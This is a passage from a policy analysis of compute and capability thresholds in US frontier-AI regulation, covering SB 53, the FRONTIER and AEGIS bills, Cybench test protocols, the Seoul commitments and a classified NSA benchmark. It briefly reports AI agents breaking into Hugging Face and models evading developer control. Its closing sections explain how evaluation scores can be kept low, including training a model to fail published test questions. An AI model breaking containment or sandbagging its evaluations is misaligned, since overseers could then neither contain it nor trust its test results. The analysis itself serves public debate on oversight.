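The report also recommends that companies tell the state every quarter what share of their computing power they use for AI systems doing AI research, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The state could then cap that share if it considered the risk unacceptable. Unlike the 10^26 threshold, the cap would depend on how a company used its computers, not on the size of any one model. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to stay under the cap unless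 the law defined AI research carefully. He also notes that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, did not include the cap among the recommendations he welcomed.

The size of the majority required will affect how strict a new law can be. Wiblin sets out three routes. An ordinary law passed in 2027 needs a simple majority but would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency law takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. A law passed in a special session, which the governor must call, needs a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, but a few of their more cautious members could still demand a weaker text in return for supporting an urgency law. If only a simple majority were required, the sponsors would not need those members' votes.

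Other governments may copy what California decides. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) considers the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 important for AI governance across the United States and abroad. The Legislature returns on 7 December 2026. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

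## The 2026 dispute in Washington over 10^25 or 10^26

At the start of December 2026, Congress still had no law on frontier AI, but its members had several competing proposals. Anthropic wanted federal duties to begin at 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, while the main House bill kept the state laws' threshold of 10^26. The proposals also differed on how large a company must be to have duties, when the government may stop a model, and whether the state laws would remain in force.

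### The competing texts

On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint that asked Congress to copy the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override those laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the company left the threshold undefined. All three state laws use 10^26, so a Congress that followed the blueprint would probably adopt that number.

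In the same week, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces some of its transparency rules almost word for word to California's SB 53, which suggests that the sponsors had a similar group of models in mind. In July they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives its threshold as 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any substantial modification. The bill, Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, repeats the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from Biden's 2023 order.

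Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework combines a threshold of 10^25 with a developer test, which a company meets by earning more than $500 million from AI or spending more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's staff later turned these ideas into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October.

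| Text | Compute threshold | Developer test | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, 2 June | Undefined | Audits for "large" developers, no figure | Overrides them on the same frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Unconfirmed, probably 10^26 | Unconfirmed | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| Anthropic's framework, 10 June | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
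| FRONTIER Act, July | Above 10^26 | None for the basic tier; two higher tiers depend on AI spending over 36 months | Overrides them permanently |
| AEGIS Act, leaked in October | Above 10^25 | Probably the framework's | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

The AEGIS entries are less certain than the others because Anthropic did not publish the draft. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the draft's threshold as 10^25. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the developer test as part of the June framework, which the draft puts into legal language.

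Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties grow with its spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits, according to PolicyRisk. King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that for very large developers, the government would also license outside organisations to judge whether the framework is adequate.

Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. They were majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. No compute threshold from these talks has become public.

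### The cutoff for stopping a model

Anthropic's draft also sets a harm cutoff for when the government may stop a model that the law already covers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

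Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered critics in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length. Cimino said the company had taken the figures directly from California law, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. But California uses the figures to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit what officials can do in an emergency. A legislator could accept 50 casualties as the threshold for requiring a company to write a plan and still find it much too high for allowing a judge to intervene.

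PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* notes that a model that threatened $900 million in damage would stay below the cutoff. Published accounts of the draft give a size for the harm but no probability. The government could not act on a 90% chance of $900 million in damage, which has an expected cost of $810 million. A 5% chance of $2 billion in damage has an expected cost of only $100 million, but the government could act on it if a judge considered 5% enough to make the risk foreseeable and imminent. How courts interpret "foreseeable" and "imminent" could therefore matter more than the choice of $1 billion over $500 million.

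Mowshowitz argued that the cutoff is too high, citing the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The break-in did not kill 50 people or cost $1 billion, so he said it would not have triggered anything, even though any reasonable person would want the company to report it. He is probably right that it would not have triggered blocking, although the cutoff concerns the risk of future harm, and a break-in can be evidence of that risk. But according to Cimino, the draft does require a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

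#### Why safety advocates consider the draft weak

Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that the blocking power would be too slow. Cimino had compared it to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces, but Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law, officials can get a temporary order before the employer has heard of the case. He wants the same for AI, so that a model is taken down before the case is argued in court. The government would also depend on evaluators whom the developers choose and pay. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one. Mowshowitz did consider one change a big improvement, because it would let a court halt a model's use inside the company as well as its public release.

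He also objected to the draft as a bargaining move, since the final law is usually weaker than the bill a company proposes. If Anthropic privately wanted stricter rules than the draft contained, it had already made concessions before negotiations began. Cimino defended the draft by saying that it did not include everything Anthropic eventually wanted in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language.

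Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but still weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz agreed with that ranking. On the compute threshold alone, Anthropic's draft would be the stronger of the two, because its number is ten times stricter. Both critics gave more weight to what the government can do to a model above the threshold than to how many models are above it.

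A coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and Consumer Reports had set out its minimum terms in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). It asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further, but specified no compute threshold. Other politicians reject the whole approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

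### Sacks's objection and the developer test

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic from the other side. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest firms, shapes regulation to its own advantage. In August 2026 he predicted that federal testing would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article strongly sympathetic to him. When the draft bill leaked, he questioned whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most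 of Silicon Valley", 24/7 Wall St. reported.

Sacks criticized the threshold again on 30 November, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his reply that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, so a 10^25 threshold lies about 100 times below the frontier and would make small firms and independent developers pay for safeguards that Anthropic can easily afford.

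His figure for the frontier is plausible. Going from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 to 10^27 takes between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every six months, the largest models would have reached 10^27 around the beginning of 2026. Many startups can also now raise enough money for a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million at the 2024 chip speed and the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier for SB 1047.

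The conclusion about small firms does not follow, because Anthropic's framework also has a developer test. A startup that spends $14 million on one training run would need about 70 such runs to reach $1 billion in research spending. The table applies the framework and the FRONTIER Act to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest model | AI revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
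|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | Exempt | Exempt |
| Startup with one very large model | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $400 million | Exempt | At least the basic tier |
| Rich company with efficient training | 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Full duties | Exempt |
| Rich company with very large models | 10^27 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Full duties | Duties depend on its spending tier |

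Only the rich company with efficient training would prefer the FRONTIER Act's threshold to Anthropic's, and that company is not small. The second startup would do better under Anthropic's proposal, despite its lower compute threshold. The Next Web expects the framework to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta (*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Any other large company with enough AI revenue or research spending would also be covered once it trained a single model above 10^25.

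Sacks's word "eventually" makes his case somewhat stronger. The framework's dollar figures are fixed, while AI revenue is growing quickly. A company that earns $50 million from AI today and triples its revenue every year would pass $500 million in just over two years. It would no longer be small, but it would face the full duties just as it began to compete with the leaders. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, where audits and evaluations work as a tollbooth for a startup entering the frontier tier. A smaller firm could also be affected indirectly if the large developers whose models it builds on raised their prices or released new models later.

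Congress could also drop the developer test during negotiations, or let a regulator change it. Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that some critics of the FRONTIER Act already worry that the regulator could move its thresholds. If the threshold were 10^25 and there were no developer test, Sacks would be right about small firms. He could have asked for a guarantee that the test stays in the law, but the reports of his November remarks don't mention him asking for one.

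The charge of capture fits other parts of Anthropic's draft better than it fits the numerical threshold. Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, and the government would face a high harm cutoff. According to CNA, the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. These provisions suit all the large developers, including Anthropic. Cimino disputes part of this, saying the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, Anthropic would gain little protection from a repeat of June, when the government used export controls to force its most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks.

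### McCandlish's disclosure

On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, changed the argument over who would bear the burden of a lower threshold. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he also thought a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believed that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than they do, though he acknowledged that he could not see their data. He called the extra coverage from a lower threshold reasonable.

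If he is right, Anthropic is the third company in the table. Most of its recent models would be exempt at a threshold of 10^26, but some or all of them would be covered at 10^25. A rival that needs 10^27 operations to train a comparable model would have duties at either threshold. Lowering the threshold would therefore burden Anthropic more than it would burden that rival, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges.

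McCandlish and Sacks can both be right about compute. The largest models may well take 10^27 operations while some of the most capable take less than a tenth of that. If so, 10^25 is "100 times below the frontier" in compute, but the phrase is misleading about capability. McCandlish argued that a law should therefore also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed his figures, and their meaning depends on what the company counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 while several versions of the mid-sized Opus did not. A mid-sized model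 may also have learned from a larger model's outputs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the figures as totals for single training runs, which would normally exclude the larger model's compute.

### Claims about compute as bargaining moves

Developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, so legislators must choose a number without knowing which models it would cover. Each developer knows this only for its own models, so what it tells Congress about the effect of a threshold is both evidence and an attempt to influence the number chosen.

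Suppose a legislator thinks a developer that supports 10^25 is equally likely to be one of two kinds. An efficient developer has most of its models between 10^25 and 10^26, so the lower threshold would give it new duties. A heavy user of compute has all its models above 10^26, so the lower threshold would add duties only for its efficient rivals. Either kind would want the legislator to believe that the proposal hurts it most, because accepting a burden is more persuasive than trying to burden competitors. If both kinds always made this claim, the legislator would learn nothing from it and would still put the chance that the developer is efficient at 50%.

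The claim becomes informative when making it falsely is risky. If an efficient developer always makes it, but a heavy user of compute does so only a quarter of the time, the chance that a developer making the claim is efficient rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. Anthropic runs some risk because it became a listed company in November, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. McCandlish also conceded that the disclosure helps rivals, who now know roughly how little compute a frontier model needs. But a reputation for efficient training is worth a lot to a company that has just sold shares to the public, so Anthropic would have had reason to publish the claim even without a bill in Congress.

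The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks, because developers of models above 10^25 already have duties in the European Union. A federal law with the same threshold would add American reports and evaluators, but companies would already have done much of the work. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists a further requirement among Amodei's November proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve its successors. If Congress tied that wait to 10^25, coverage would become much more burdensome for a company whose best models are just above that threshold.

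Opponents of 10^25 have private information too. A large developer with many models between 10^25 and 10^26 could oppose the lower threshold by pointing to the startups that Sacks describes, without mentioning its own models. Sacks is not a developer, and his 10^27 figure is an estimate of what others have done.

#### What would settle the facts

The two companies that have published most about their training chose a different measure. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models on 22 November, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model, and Anthropic answered on 4 December with the same curve for Claude. Pretraining loss does not reveal how many operations the training took, so the curves cannot show which models lie between 10^25 and 10^26. The following disclosures would:

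- **Compute by band.** Each developer could tell a regulator which of its 2026 models took 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which took 10^26 to 10^27, and which took more. Bands would reveal less to competitors than exact totals, and they are enough to show whom each threshold covers.
- **A common way of counting.** The totals are comparable only if every company includes reinforcement learning and treats alike the compute behind a larger model from which a smaller one learned.
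- **The money of companies outside the top five.** Sacks's forecast depends on how many other firms have trained a model above 10^25 and how close they are to $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.
- **The full text of the AEGIS Act.** Anthropic could publish it and show whether the developer test is in the draft and who could change it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has already seen some of the evidence. From August to October, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including how much compute each kind of training used. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's report, states that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. With Anthropic's permission, METR could still confirm or deny that most of the Claude models it saw took fewer than 10^26 operations to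 train, without publishing any totals.

Once one company has proved its figures, legislators could start to suspect those that refuse to do the same, since a developer with nothing between 10^25 and 10^26 could easily show that it has no stake in the choice. This works only if providing proof places little burden on companies. A company that fears giving away its training methods may stay silent whatever its figures are.

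### The veto, the new Congress and the state laws

The Congress that received these texts ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November elections, which makes a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Mowshowitz had argued in October that supporters of strict rules should wait for the new Congress rather than accept a compromise from the old one. He also noted that Meta had withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm campaigns.

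President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The deciding votes therefore belong to people much more sceptical of regulation than the average Democrat.

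If they refuse, the fallback is the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so Trump dislikes this fallback too. Replacing the state laws is the main thing a federal bill can offer him. Cimino acknowledged that the same problem exists in Congress, where some members are reluctant to pass any bill that does not also limit regulation.

In an invented example, the president's ideal threshold has an exponent of 28, the majority in Congress wants 25, and state laws use 26. If only the threshold mattered, the president would accept nothing below 26 and the majority nothing above it, so a federal law could only repeat the state threshold. Now suppose the president would give up 0.8 of a point in the exponent to override the states, and the majority would need a gain of 0.4 to accept the override. The president would then accept any exponent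 down to 25.2, and the majority any exponent up to 25.6, so they could agree on a threshold between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. If the majority needed more than the president would give up, no threshold would satisfy both.

California may strengthen its law in 2027. If the states moved to 10^25 themselves, the president would have more reason to want a federal law, but the majority in the example would already have its preferred number and would lose something by letting Congress replace it. Bullock would bring the sides together differently, by narrowing the override. He would accept a federal law that replaced only the state rules it duplicates, such as those on audits and incident reports. He believes many opponents of the Great American AI Act would then support it or stay neutral.

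Anthropic has changed its position since October on whether federal law should override state rules. Its leaked draft would have overridden several kinds of them. After criticism, Cimino promised to revise that part, and on 30 November Amodei asked for federal minimum requirements that states could exceed. This change removes most of what Democrats and safety groups would lose from a federal law at 10^25, but also most of what Trump would gain by signing one.

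## Thresholds based on capability tests

Sam McCandlish's suggestion that legislators should also consider what a model can do is appealing because training compute is only a proxy for capability. But a test score is harder to agree on than a compute threshold, which requires only one number and a way of counting. For a test of hacking skill, for example, legislators have to settle which tasks the model attempts, how much help it gets, how many tries it has and what score counts as a pass.

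### The protocol as part of the number

*Cybench*, a test that Andy Zhang, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024, shows how much these choices matter. It contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which an AI system must find a weakness in software and use it to recover a hidden string of text. The researchers scored each model in three ways: whether it solved the task when given nothing else, whether it solved the task when led through it by a series of smaller questions, and what share of those questions it answered correctly.

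| Model | Tasks solved without guidance | Tasks solved with guidance | Smaller questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

These models are long out of date, but a different one leads each column. If a law covered any model that solved at least 16% of the tasks, it would cover only Claude 3.5 Sonnet if the models were tested without guidance, and only GPT-4o if they were tested with it. The margins are also thin. Without guidance, Claude solved seven tasks and GPT-4o solved five. Even if a model's underlying success rate stayed at 17.5%, chance would typically move its score by about six percentage points from one set of 40 similar tasks to the next.

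The choice of tasks matters as much. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Dropping the hardest tasks would raise every score without any model improving.

*Cybench* gave each model one attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues tested the effect of more attempts, using 300 real software faults that a model had to repair. An openly downloadable DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% when it was allowed 250 attempts and a fault counted as fixed if any attempt worked. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt, so a weaker model with enough attempts could outscore a stronger one limited to one.

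The number of tries a test should allow depends on the danger being tested for. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and can keep trying until one does. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may have no safe way to check the result, so a success rate of one in 250 would be much less useful to them.

The pass mark therefore means little by itself. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

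1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a test task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Suppose a developer proposes to cover models with at least a 50% chance of success in one attempt, and a campaign group proposes at least a 90% chance in 50 attempts. The campaign group's rule covers this model and the developer's does not, even though the campaign group's higher pass mark looks more lenient. A party can therefore concede the pass mark in public and regain everything it gave up by changing the number of attempts in a technical annex.

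Black's theorem also may not apply to thresholds based on capability tests, because it assumes single-peaked preferences. Compute thresholds form a single scale, since every model covered at 10^26 operations is also covered at 10^25. Two test protocols may cover different models, as in the two *Cybench* columns, so the parties cannot always order them from strict to lenient. Without such an order, preferences may not be single-peaked.

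### Seoul and the agreement to have no common number

The first large international attempt to agree on capability thresholds produced no common threshold or test. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to set its own thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it had chosen them, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

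The frameworks that followed define even the same risk differently. The definitions below are from the companies' 2025 versions and cover AI help with biological or chemical weapons. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the model must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
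| Anthropic, third safety level | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Help significantly in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Not stated in the definition |
| Meta, "critical" level | Depends on the weapon, from low-skilled to highly skilled people | Uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | What people could do without the model |

The last column probably matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the models already on the market and a 5% chance with a new model. The new model makes the chance five times as high as it was in 2021 but only a quarter higher than it is with existing models, so Meta could reasonably conclude that the model does not "uniquely" enable anything. On Meta's definition, each dangerous model that a rival releases makes the next one easier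 to justify. OpenAI's baseline stays fixed, although its framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

None of the definitions contains a number. The companies decide what "meaningful" or "significantly" means when they design their own tests, and those tests have not always been conclusive. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level. In both cases, the company acted because it could no longer show that the model was safe. That working threshold is stricter than the written definition but depends more on staff judgement.

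#### Why a procedure was easier to agree on

The Seoul outcome makes sense if each company could fall back on its own number. Suppose one company wants strict safeguards once a model passes 20% of some set of tests, and another wants them at 80%. Any common pass mark is at least 30 points from what one of them wants. That company will accept it only if binding its rival to the same rule matters more to it than those 30 points. With 16 companies from several continents, including Zhipu AI in China and Mistral in France, there was little chance that all of them would value a common rule so highly. Under the text they signed, every company kept its preferred threshold and also got public credit for taking part. The host governments got a long list of signatures, which they might have lost by insisting on a number.

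The procedure puts some pressure on companies, because ignoring a published threshold can embarrass them and outsiders can compare the documents. But METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so several signatories had missed the deadline. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals due in Paris, but the Paris summit ended without any.

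Two later efforts partly narrowed the differences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published guidance on the types of threshold a company might use and on how to run capability tests. The guidance gives its members a common vocabulary, but they still choose their own pass marks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, goes further. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, so they may not get a low score by testing weakly. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. Each company then defines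 its own measurable tiers for each risk and explains which it considers acceptable.

The code therefore standardises much of the protocol but lets the company set the pass mark. The Commission can object if it finds the tiers inadequate, so the company, like the school officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model, can propose the most lenient tiers that the Commission would rather accept than contest. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

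The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 follows the Seoul pattern. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement does not mention a test score that would trigger these steps.

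### One official and a classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order provides for a common threshold but keeps it secret. Section 3(a) gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns that determination to the director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, but makes the decision alone.

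The phrase "such a determination" is slightly ambiguous. Literally, it refers to the threshold, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the director's decision on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) attributes both powers to the director and objects that no outsider can catch a mistake when the same official sets the standard and applies it. If that reading is right, the director could alter a borderline model's result by changing either the threshold or how the agency runs the test.

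Designation has limited formal consequences. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or officials drew the criteria too narrowly.

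In practice, refusing may be risky. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, even though it had given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The article also cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A developer will accept a lower threshold and a more burdensome process if it thinks the alternative to voluntary review is a sudden export ban rather than no review.

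#### What the companies asked for

The order told officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, and Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that they submitted edits in late July. The edits are not public. Axios reported only that companies wanted to know early whether a model under development was likely to be covered, which any developer would want wherever the threshold was set.

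Anthropic's chief executive had called in June for the government to be able to block the release of unsafe frontier models, so the company accepted some cutoff. OpenAI's June blueprint for Congress left its threshold undefined. Neither statement specifies what score on a secret hacking test the company would have chosen.

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Attendees were not allowed to scan or photograph the document. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. A month later, a second Axios report titled *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who summed up the definition as the government telling companies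 "you know what I mean".

The three conditions do not fit together well, because a hacking benchmark measures what a model can do, which has nothing to do with whether the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical settings that others need to run it themselves. An openly released model would be exempt under this definition however well it scored. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exemption covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering an extension to open models.

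What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time. If a model that can hack into power stations is at the frontier in August, a competitor's model with the same ability may be ordinary by the following spring. On a strict reading, the second model would not be covered, even though it could be just as dangerous to national security. A fixed score on the classified benchmark would avoid this, but outsiders do not know how the benchmark relates to the framework's definition.

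### Whose preference a secret cutoff reflects

The order names the NSA's director as the person who decides the threshold. The director may want a fairly low one, since each additional covered model gives the government early access to a new hacking tool and a chance to repair its own systems first. Shortages of staff and secure computers would favor a higher one. This is a guess based on the agency's duties, as the director has not published a preferred threshold or a reason for the threshold.

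The evidence is better on who had a chance to influence the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the previews, and that more than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Five Democratic senators had already asked for details. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

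The three large developers commented on the framework, but there is no evidence that they saw or changed the benchmark. The exemption for open models doesn't by itself show who asked for it, because the people Nolan describes disagree about whom it helps. Some think it helps companies that are trying to catch up, because they avoid the review. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

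In California, two dated versions of SB 53 show what Wiener changed and when. The equivalent evidence here would be the July draft, the companies' edits and the final framework. If officials had first decided some points differently and the final text moved towards the companies' edits on them, the companies probably had influence. Releasing these documents would not require the NSA to reveal any test questions.

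Without them, outsiders could try to infer the threshold from the government's decisions. If officials reviewed one model and waived another, and both had scores on a similar public test, the threshold would presumably lie between the two scores. But developers don't have to announce a designation, and *Cybench* shows that two tests of the same skill can rank models differently. Large developers can infer the threshold more easily than newcomers because they learn a little more about where it is each time they submit a model.

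There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Hickok accepts that publishing it could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to fail the published questions without reducing its general ability. Neither reason requires secrecy about who chose the pass mark, how many attempts the test allows or how many models have crossed the threshold.

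The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centres with security clearance would assess the benchmark. The centres receive no money from the developers, and government officials would still make the final decision. This would reduce the risk of error but cause some delay, and the public would have to trust the assessors instead of the director.

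Foreign governments could provide another check, but the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1. If the institute can examine a model only after the NSA has decided, it may find any error too late to affect the release.

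### Capability or compute

A capability test can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, such as the recent Claude models that McCandlish described. It could also exempt a model that took 10^27 operations to train but proved harmless. These are large advantages if the law is meant to prevent a particular harm.

But a test covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. The NSA's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that is useless at hacking could be exempt even if it is very good at designing biological viruses. A compute threshold applies regardless of the type of danger, so it also covers dangers that nobody has foreseen.

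Before a model is released, a regulator can verify compute more easily than a test result, because checking a test result requires the model, skilled staff and the exact protocol. After release, outsiders who can only use the model over the internet can repeat a published test on it but cannot measure how many operations went into it. They may get a lower score than the developer did, because the public version often refuses dangerous requests.

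The larger weakness is that a legal cutoff rewards low scores. Developers want to score well in public rankings, so they give their models good tools and many attempts. If a high score brings new duties, they gain by testing less thoroughly. Without falsifying anything, they can stop after one attempt, use basic tools or choose harder tasks, and defend each choice on reasonable scientific grounds. A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by using less training compute, but it then usually has to accept a weaker model or find a more efficient way to train.

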